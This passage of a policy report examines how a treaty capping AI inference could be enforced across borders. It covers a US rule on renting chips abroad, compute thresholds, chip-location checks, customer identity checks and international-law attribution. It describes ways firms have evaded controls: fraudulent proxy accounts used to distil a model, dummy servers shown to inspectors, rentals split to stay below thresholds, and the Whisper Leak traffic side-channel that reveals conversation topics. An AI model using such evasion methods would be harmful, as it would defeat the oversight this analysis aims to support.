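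## Renting chips in another country

In the rented-chip case, the Munich firm itself runs an open-weight model on chips it rents by the hour from a cloud company in São Paulo. The cloud company supplies the chips, power, cooling and network connection, and may not know the chips are running a language model.

US export law did not cover such rentals for many years. It has restricted them since 19 November 2026, because Chinese companies were renting American AI chips abroad that they could not buy without a licence. The drafters of the new rule had to decide whom to count as the customer and how much rented computing is enough to matter. The drafters of a treaty limiting the world's inference would have to decide the same things, although the rule was written for a different purpose.

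### Rental and API access

Compute rental and API access differ in who chooses the software, who holds the weights and who can read the requests. An API provider runs its own software, usually keeps the weights private, and must decrypt every prompt to process it. A cloud company that rents out chips normally sees only the customer's account, the number of chips, the hours used and the amount of traffic.

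| Service | Who chooses the model | Who holds the weights | Who can read the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Customer, from the provider's list | Provider | Provider |
| Dedicated private endpoint | Customer, from the provider's list | Provider | Provider |
| Customer's own model behind a provider's API | Customer | Both | Provider |
| Rented server preloaded with an open model | Customer, who can replace it | Customer | Customer |
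| Empty rented server | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Renting a server preloaded with an open model is compute rental, even though the customer can query the model within minutes, as with an API. The customer has administrator rights and can delete the model, install another and keep the cloud company from seeing the requests. If the cloud company withheld those rights and accepted only prompts, it would be selling API access, even with the same hardware, model and hourly price.

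A dedicated private endpoint is API access, though it can look like rental. A provider might reserve 64 chips for one bank, run its own closed model on them and charge by the hour, but the bank can't copy the weights or change the software. Because all 64 chips serve only the bank, they are easier to count by user than chips behind a shared service, and a cap on capacity could assign them to the bank's state.

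Some services let customers upload their own model weights, which the provider runs behind an API. The provider can count the tokens, so a limit on the amount of use could rely on its records. A limit on which models may run would have to make the customer responsible for compliance, because the provider may not know what the weights can do.

Companies could avoid a home-state rule by paying a foreign provider to run the model for them. Under that rule, the Munich firm's rented chips count against Germany because the firm runs the model. If it instead paid a company in São Paulo to rent the same chips, load the same model and sell it access, the provider would be Brazilian and the requests would go uncounted. To prevent this, a treaty could treat the firm as the provider whenever it specified the model and had exclusive use of the chips, though this would also cover many dedicated endpoints.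 A user-state rule would count the requests against Germany in either case.

### How US law came to cover rentals

In January 2009 BIS, the US export-control agency, advised that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS likewise did not consider it an export to let foreigners use a program on an American server if they could not download it. A customer in Beijing who rented a server in Oregon received only the results, not the server.

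The gap became more important once the United States restricted sales of AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company is elsewhere. Under this headquarters test, an exporter needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent them from a locally owned data centre because BIS did not treat rental as an export.

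The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have dealt with part of this problem. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, it would have required buyers in listed allied countries to promise, for certain transactions, not to transfer the chips outside those countries, including by renting them out as infrastructure as a service. The decision not to enforce the rule confused exporters, because the rule had moved the headquarters test to a different section of the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that the test still applied. It also allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had until further notice.

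In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The November rule relies instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department issued it without the usual prior notice and comment, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. According to a BIS (2026) press release, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips.

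### The rule step by step

The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them to certain customers. Some reports describe it, less precisely, as treating remote access as an export. The main provision is in the export regulations at 15 C.F.R. § 744.24.

Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 Nvidia H200s from an American supplier for a data centre in Osaka. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated computing speed, so its TPP is also 15,840.

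The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing to or for a company that meets the headquarters test. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The Singaporean company counts as Chinese because its parent is in Shanghai.

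A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total. The 1,000 rented chips come to 15.84 million TPP, so the supplier has to apply for a licence, and BIS decides case by case. As the rule is worded, the requirement covers every chip for the data centre, so the supplier would need a licence for all 2,000, including those for Japanese customers. This gives the Osaka company a reason to serve Chinese customers from a separate site.

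Using a second site helps only if the two sites are independent. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two Osaka sites with a common load balancer would probably count as one.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. BIS refers in one place to computing for "companies" and in another to computing for "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese firms that each rented 100 H200s in the same Osaka data centre would exceed the threshold if BIS counted them together, but none would come close to it alone.

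The rule also covers indirect supply. If the Singaporean company had no Chinese owner but sublet its 1,000 chips to a firm in Shanghai, the Osaka data centre would still be providing computing to a Chinese company. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) had already warned that US controls stay with a chip permanently and that foreign operators could be liable because of their tenants and sub-tenants. The controls also still apply to an American chip built into a foreign-made server.

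A change of use can trigger the licence requirement later, even if no chips move. The Osaka company would be below the threshold if it first rented out 600 chips (9.5 million TPP), but it would need its own licence if it raised that to 800 (12.7 million TPP).

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the most serious threat to a foreign operator is probably losing its next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

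BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. This presumably helps companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the exemption is hard to police. A data-centre operator that rents out chips doesn't normally see what customers run on them, and a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and run a language model at night.

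The separate licence requirement for shipments to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries applies no matter who will rent the chips. American companies keep their exemption by filing monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and BIS lists possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. A Brazilian cloud company buying chips to rent to the Munich firm would now need a US licence, even though neither company is Chinese.

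### What 12 million TPP could serve

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,840 | About 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | About 5,070 |

The figure for the B200, a newer chip in wide use, is its 4,500 trillion operations per second multiplied by the 8-bit length of each operation. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 758 of them draw roughly 1 megawatt, which is small for a data centre. But 758 H100s is 47 times the 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters in MIRI's draft treaty, and their combined speed is about three quarters of the level at which Aguirre's reporting duties would begin.

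Those 758 chips could give 16 million people ten 500-token answers each per day, if requests arrived evenly around the clock. This assumes that the model has 40 billion active parameters, and so needs about 80 billion operations per token, and that the chips achieve 10% of their rated speed. They would then produce about 940,000 tokens per second, or 81 billion a day.

Long prompts reduce the number of people who can be served under the threshold. The 96-chip system in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, which handles prompts of about 27,000 tokens, has a combined TPP of about 660,000. Eighteen such systems would fit under the threshold and generate about 5 billion tokens a day, enough for only about 1 million people with the same usage.

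TPP is also a better measure of capacity for training than for inference. It counts arithmetic but not memory speed, which matters more for writing answers. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads its memory slightly faster, at 4 terabytes per second versus 3.35. A treaty that counted capacity only in TPP would treat 5,070 H20s as equal to 758 H100s, although the H20s could read memory about eight times as fast in total. This would give companies a reason to buy chips like the H20 for inference.

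The threshold would do little to stop a customer from running a single dangerous model. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on 16 H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total (80 gigabytes each). A customer could therefore run 47 copies without reaching 12 million TPP.

### Inference, training and API use under the rule

In the rule's opening pages, BIS is mostly concerned with training, but the restriction also covers inference. BIS writes that it aims to restrict computing power that companies can use for "training or running of advanced SI models". (Following an executive order, the rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI in general.) The exception for recommender systems supports this reading. These systems mostly run inference, scoring posts or products for each user, so BIS would have had less need to exempt them if the rule covered only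 training. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s in Osaka is therefore above the threshold whether it uses them to train a model or to serve one.

BIS's opening summary leaves unclear whether ordinary API use also counts. It covers direct and indirect access to computing power, and computing that a data centre provides "to or for" a company that meets the headquarters test. On a broad reading, a Chinese company that sends millions of requests a day to a model in Osaka has indirect access to computing power, and the data centre is computing for the company.

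Two points favor a narrower reading. First, BIS explains the rule as a restriction on Chinese companies' remote access to the chips themselves, and an API customer controls no chips. Second, BIS for years did not consider hosted software an export, and Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows this position without entirely reversing it.

The broad reading is also hard to apply because the result depends on how the customer's chips are counted. Suppose a provider has 40,000 H100s and a Chinese customer's requests take up 2% of their time. The customer uses the equivalent of 800 chips by share of work, or 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. The total is zero if BIS counts only chips reserved for the customer, and 634 million TPP if it counts every chip that might handle one of the customer's requests. BIS would have to choose one of these methods before a provider could know whether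 it needed a licence.

The narrow reading therefore seems more likely for ordinary API access. Dedicated endpoints are less clear, because a provider that reserved 800 H100s for a Chinese company would know exactly how much TPP it was supplying. Much depends on how BIS defines the provision of computing power. Companies can ask for clarification in comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The rule applies regardless of where the users are. If a Chinese AI company rents chips in Malaysia to serve customers in Indonesia, the rule applies even though nobody in China uses the service, because the Chinese company is renting the chips. But if a Malaysian company runs one of DeepSeek's published models for its own customers, it isn't supplying computing to DeepSeek. Chinese open-weight models can therefore keep running on American chips in Southeast Asia, as long as somebody else operates them.

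### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centres

Some known rentals were far above the threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. At eight H100s per server, the servers would total 38 million TPP, about three times the threshold. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If they performed like B200s, they had about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Both rentals predate the new rule.

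The Malaysian case involved suitcases of data because the chips were used for training. A company that rents chips for inference has to send the weights only once, and its users' questions and answers need very little bandwidth. Renting for inference would therefore be much harder to notice from the movement of people or data.

Renting is only one way for Chinese companies to get American computing power. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would equal about a million H100s, roughly nine times the number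 implied by Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through Malaysia. Epoch AI's estimate covers only that route, but the gap suggests that nobody has a reliable total.

Companies can also obtain some chips legally. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case consideration of applications to export chips such as the H200 to China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to respond to the November rule by training models at home and running inference abroad. The rule also covers inference, so to run their models abroad they would need licences, sites below the threshold, or partners without Chinese owners.

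Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, but the requirement doesn't affect Chinese customers who rent chips that stay in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS released its rule, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026), a South Korean news report. Such a law could give Malaysia its own records of who rents the chips, which it would need if it joined an inference limit. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted in the same report that the US rule would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across the region.

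In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The charges did not concern rental, and an openly Chinese-owned customer that signs an honest contract deceives nobody. A host state that wanted to restrict rentals would need a law that covered them directly.

The rule has begun to affect business. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule's release. The total doesn't measure how much computing Chinese companies have lost, because a contract on hold may resume once the data centre gets a licence, and a customer who cancels may find chips elsewhere. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Data centres with many small Chinese customers would benefit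 most from clarification, since they may not know whether they are above the threshold.

### From an export control to a treaty limit

The US rule shows that a government can set conditions on rentals in a country whose government hasn't agreed to them. The operator of the Osaka data centre accepts American conditions because it wants more American chips. A group of parties that included the United States could use the same leverage over a cloud company in São Paulo. A group without the main chip-producing countries would have much less leverage, and a cloud company that bought Chinese chips could ignore its conditions.

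The United States used chip export controls because it has no direct authority over a company in Shanghai. Germany has authority over the Munich firm, so it could require the firm to report every chip it rents abroad and count the inference against Germany's limit, without involving the Brazilian cloud company or any chip supplier. This makes rental by known, law-abiding companies easier to regulate than a foreign-served API, where the foreign provider holds the records. Export-style controls would be useful mainly against customers who hide their identity.

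The US threshold would be a poor model for a cap on inference. Suppose the Munich firm rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies. Each rental comes to 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, but the firm controls 7,000 chips in total. The slow connections between sites would be a serious handicap in training one large model, but for inference the firm could run separate copies of the model at each site and lose very little. A treaty cap would have to apply to a customer's total chips across all sites and cloud companies, and no single cloud company knows that total.

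The US licence also doesn't depend on how many requests the chips answer. Under a limit on use, 700 busy chips should count for more than 700 idle ones, so the parties would need regular reports from whoever runs the model. When the chips are rented, the customer runs the model and has a reason to underreport its use.

Beijing has no reason to help BIS discover that a Singaporean tenant belongs to a company in Shanghai. If China joined an inference limit, the agreement could require it to identify its companies' foreign subsidiaries and supply their rental records. The headquarters test might then work better than it does in an export control against an unwilling state, at least for companies whose governments had joined.

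## What a state can verify about foreign chips and customers

To apply an inference limit across a border, a party has to establish where the chips are, who the customer is, which model ran and how much it ran. The companies involved already know most of this. How much a government knows depends on which of these companies it can order to hand over records, and on whether the host state lets anyone check those records against the machines.

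### Who holds the evidence

| Fact | Foreign-service case | Offshore-fleet case | Rented-chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Brazilian provider | Californian provider | Brazilian cloud company |
| Who the customer is | Brazilian provider, German customer | Californian provider, German customer | Brazilian cloud company, Munich firm |
| Which model ran | Brazilian provider | Californian provider | Munich firm |
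| How much it ran | Brazilian provider; the customer has invoices | Californian provider; the customer has invoices | Munich firm has token counts; the cloud company has chip-hours |
| Who must answer to a party | German customer | Californian provider, German customer | Munich firm |

In the foreign-service case, if Brazil refuses all inspections, Germany can still estimate fairly well how many tokens its own businesses bought by adding up their invoices and logs. It learns little about private users and can't tell whether the model named on an invoice is the one that produced the output.

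In the offshore-fleet case, the United States can demand the company's records and punish false reporting, but it can't check the records against what the chips did. It can still compare the reported output with the fleet's estimated capacity. On the assumptions used earlier for 758 H100s, a fleet of 5,000 could generate over 500 billion tokens a day. If the company reported only 10 billion, regulators would ask what the other chips were doing. The company could answer that they were idle or training a model, and nobody could disprove this without access to the site.

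When the Munich firm rents chips, it counts tokens and the cloud company bills for chip-hours, so there are two independent records. If the firm reported few tokens but had a large bill, it would have to explain the difference. But it could also hide the whole rental, and Germany would then have to find it through payments or the cloud company.

### Methods that need no permission, and methods that do

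A party could try to find the data centre itself. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s by their figures, because such sites need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. In the test they cite, an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

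That leaves a lot of inference undetected. With short prompts, 10,000 H100s could generate ten 500-token answers a day for more than 200 million people. Satellites also can't show who uses a building's chips or what they use them for.

Sales records are a better guide to who owns AI chips than to where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it searched only large sites. This favours a home-state rule, which depends on who runs the chips, over a host-state rule, but an owner may rent its chips to somebody else.

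The literature on verification mostly assumes more cooperation than Brazil is offering here. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. National intelligence is the only one they suggest a state might manage alone, and they call its effectiveness unclear. They expect that states could get around the technical approaches until research progresses substantially. Their study also covers only the use of thousands of chips for months, while a dangerous model may fit on 16.

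Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification but say it needs some participation from the monitored countries. Most of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. Physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, but a host state that refuses inspections withholds that access.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. They acknowledge that most of these rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner. The table combines their methods with those from the other studies.

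| Method | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A data centre of about 10 megawatts or more | Nobody's |
| National intelligence | Possibly any of the facts, with uncertain results | Nobody's |
| Aerial photographs | Buildings in more detail | Host state, for airspace |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that stays constant day and night | Local utility |
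| Signal delay | That a chip is near a known server | Chip owner |
| Recall of random chips | That particular chips are in the country | Chip owner |
| Audit of cloud records | Computing supplied to each customer | Cloud company |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Chip owner and host state |

Methods that need only the owner's cooperation are useful for offshore fleets, because the owner answers to a party even though the host state doesn't. For example, Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors randomly pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy or consulate. The US consulate in São Paulo could receive the Californian company's chips without any inspector entering a Brazilian data centre. Brazil might forbid this, and the test shows only that the chips are in Brazil, not how they are used.

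Even a visit to the site isn't conclusive. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

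For rented chips, they propose audits of how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer, using this formula:

computing (FLOP) = peak speed per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose the Munich firm rents 700 H100s for 90 days. At 10% utilisation, the chips perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 40% about 2 × 10^24. The cloud company knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the rental, but it may have to guess the utilisation or infer it from power use, so its estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of four. Avellar and Grunewald also want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer can split its work among several companies.

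### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank where Grunewald works, describes how a "landmark" server at a known place can check it. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, satellite navigation is less suitable because an owner can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them.

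At the fibre speed of 200,000 km per second, a reply that takes *t* seconds there and back puts the chip within this distance of the landmark:

maximum distance = *t*/2 × 200,000 km

A reply in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Frankfurt, this rules out São Paulo, which is almost ten times as far away, but the chip could be in Germany or Switzerland. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be there, across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, or in Jakarta. Central Singapore is about 20 km from Johor, so ruling Johor out would require a reply within 0.2 milliseconds. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay, so even a chip in Singapore might fail that test. The 1,000 km limit also assumes fibre. An owner with a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster, could answer in 10 milliseconds from 1,500 km away.

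Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented chips. In one test, of a chip supposedly in Sofia, the tightest distance bound was 3,168 km. They ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world, but needed other network evidence to rule out Reykjavik. They did better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. Using 168 of its probes, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its stated data centre, and in another test an older chip within 270 km. The probe nearest the B200 got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip was at most 79 km away. Even a delay that short from a landmark in Singapore would still leave Johor possible.

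Alpay and Alpay point out that a fast reply proves a chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove it is far away, because the owner can add delay. The owner can also switch the chip off or refuse the test. The method therefore suits a company that wants to prove where its chips are, but it can't find chips that an owner is hiding.

A treaty could use this by requiring owners to prove where their chips are. Under a host-state rule, a company might falsely claim that chips in Virginia were in São Paulo, where no limit applies. It could delay the chips' replies to an American landmark to make them seem farther away, but it couldn't get a reply from Virginia to a landmark in São Paulo in less than about 77 milliseconds. If the parties counted every registered chip against the home state until it answered a Brazilian landmark quickly enough, the company would gain nothing by refusing the test.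 This wouldn't require inspections in Brazil, though someone would have to protect the landmark from tampering.

The company could still cheat by having another chip in São Paulo answer for the one in Virginia. The secret key is meant to prevent this, but an owner with laboratory equipment might extract it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They ran a test program on 24 H200s and matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, and 100% when they used the better of two runs. They don't yet know whether this would work for many more chips or after years of use.

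Timing is another problem because the program takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the network delay it is meant to measure. If an owner made it run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would allow the chip to be 2,900 km farther away.

Cost is not the main obstacle to checking where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has built an optional version that roughly locates a chip, according to a Reuters report cited in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. But none of these systems shows whether a chip is serving a model, or for whom.

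### Checking who the customer is

A provider or cloud company can check a customer's identity documents, ownership, payment details and network address, but these can point to different countries. An engineer working in Munich might hold a Brazilian passport, use an account that an American parent company pays for, and connect through a VPN server in Zurich. A user-state rule would count the engineer's requests against Germany, but none of the four checks would point there.

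Ownership is the most useful thing to check about business customers, but also the easiest for them to complicate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters collect the names of parent companies, beneficial owners and executives in high-risk cases and screen them with automated databases. An incomplete database can miss a well-concealed owner, and a check before a sale does not show who uses the chips a year later.

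A US rule already requires exporters to disclose some information about foreign chip users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened case-by-case review of H200 exports to China. An exporter seeking this review must list any intended remote users who would rent computing on the chips and who are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It must also describe how the buyer will check its customers and keep out prohibited users, such as military ones.

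The exporter gets the names from the buyer or another company in the deal, so the government receives them second-hand. The list covers intended users at the time of the application. It includes those who rent compute but not those who call a model through an API. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of the application.

An inference agreement could adapt the idea. If a São Paulo cloud company wanted chips from a party, the seller could require the company to provide a regularly updated list of its customers from party states. Germany could then compare the list with what the Munich firm had reported. The firm could no longer hide a rental by leaving it out of its report, unless it used a front company or the cloud company helped to conceal it.

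### Regional restrictions and proxy accounts

Some AI companies already try to exclude whole countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the ban to organisations operating anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. This resembles the headquarters test in US export law. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

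These restrictions are a good test of customer checks, because the provider runs the service, can examine every request and wants to keep certain users out. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both report large-scale evasion. A provider in a country outside the agreement would have less reason to try to keep those users out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, so a rule that examined only heavy users might have missed many of these accounts. One proxy service, a business that resells access, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed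 the requests used for training with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. A foreign government would have almost none of this. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but by then Anthropic had answered many of the requests. Anthropic's figures also include only the activity it detected.

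OpenAI described the same problem in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routing services to hide where requests came from, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were evading its controls. In April, Mahmood, a policy researcher, told the committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. Another House committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries even after American companies tightened their controls, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

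Some customers may not need fake accounts to reach a model. Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly reached Claude through routes that included foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. When a user goes through a reseller or cloud company, the provider's records may show only that intermediary. A user-state rule would then count the requests against the wrong country unless each intermediary passed on the user's location.

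Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, according to 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, an article on a Chinese business site. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one in nine appeals but less than 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Enforcement can therefore cost a provider a lot of revenue, though this estimate also covers every kind of violation. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that preventing misuse conflicts with keeping products easy to use.

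Stricter identity checks can also exclude the wrong people. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 users said Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. A user-state rule should count that subscriber's requests against New Zealand, but a Russian passport is not evidence of where its holder lives.

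### What encrypted traffic reveals

A government that gets no records from the provider could monitor the connections that enter its territory. Encryption hides the content but not the addresses at each end or the size and timing of the packets. A model's answer, sent token by token, arrives as a long series of small packets, which looks different from a web page loading.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the pattern of packet sizes and timings can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model without anyone decrypting it. Their attack, Whisper Leak, used recordings of this pattern from 28 models to train software that recognised conversations about a chosen topic, often with high accuracy. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, then began adding random text to their answers to disguise the pattern. A provider could also send each answer all at once,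 and a VPN can hide which service the user is calling.

Even a perfect reading of the traffic wouldn't show how much computing took place. A 500-token answer uses the same bandwidth whether the model uses 4 billion parameters per token or 400 billion, although the larger model does roughly 100 times as much arithmetic. A model may also generate 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before it writes those 500. The observer would see only a pause, which could equally mean the service was busy.

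Germany could therefore use traffic data to estimate which foreign services are popular, or to check whether a blocked service still has users. It couldn't use the data to count requests against a limit in FLOP or GPU-hours. Usage would be somewhat easier to estimate if the limit were in output tokens, but only for services that streamed their answers without disguising them.

### The privacy objection

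These checks would create records of who uses AI, from where and how much. Such records are sensitive because people ask AI systems about illnesses, legal trouble and politics. A provider might have to collect passports it would not otherwise need, and pass data to a foreign government that users cannot hold to account. Whisper Leak showed that traffic monitoring can also reveal sensitive topics, even when the words stay encrypted.

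One answer is that verifying a cap on total use requires only totals, not the content of conversations. The Brazilian provider could report how many tokens it sends to Germany each day, and an independent auditor could check a sample of accounts without giving either government the account holders' names. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend technology that lets inspectors test a claim without seeing the underlying data. They would also limit verification to large-scale computing to exempt small users.

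Identity checks could also be limited to large customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers above a set number of GPU-hours. By contrast, the checks Anthropic introduced in July 2026 apply to private accounts and not to business customers, according to *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification*.

A threshold protects ordinary users, but large customers can evade it by splitting their use among many accounts, as the proxy service with 20,000 accounts did. To detect this, a provider has to compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of use across all accounts, including small ones. If the parties only want to cap total use, they can accept some evasion and collect less data. Neither totals nor a threshold would be enough to prevent all use of a dangerous model.

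## Which state is answerable under international law

Suppose perfect records show that the Californian company served 30 billion tokens a day from São Paulo and reported none of them. The other parties would still have to work out which government, if any, had broken its obligations. International law treats this as three separate issues. Jurisdiction concerns which states may regulate the company. Attribution of conduct concerns whether the company's acts count as a state's acts. Responsibility concerns whether a state has breached a duty it owes to other states.

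Brazil, the United States and Germany may each claim authority over part of what happens when the company answers the engineer in Munich. But none of these governments has run any inference itself, so whether one of them is responsible depends on what it had promised or otherwise owed.

A state that has jurisdiction isn't obliged to use it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states may apply their laws to a good deal of conduct abroad. But a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The United States could therefore make unreported inference in São Paulo a crime for the Californian company and fine it in California, but it could not send officers to São Paulo to switch off the chips unless Brazil agreed.

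### Counting tokens and attributing conduct

The word "attribution" has two meanings here. An attribution rule for inference only assigns a request to a limit, whereas in the law of responsibility, attribution means attaching an act or omission to a state. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had to clarify a similar ambiguity in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, because climate scientists use the word for estimating how much each cause contributed to an event.

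In the earlier hypothetical example, 125 billion tokens a day count against state A under a home-state rule and 95 billion under a host-state rule. If A's limit is 110 billion, A exceeds it under the first rule but not the second. However, companies generated all of these tokens, and their doing so was not an act of state A under either rule.

Whether A has breached the treaty depends on how the treaty words A's duty. If A promised that its total "shall not exceed" 110 billion, which lawyers call an obligation of result, it is in breach at 125 billion however hard it tried to stay below. If it promised to take all reasonable measures, an obligation of conduct, the other parties have to show which ones it failed to take.

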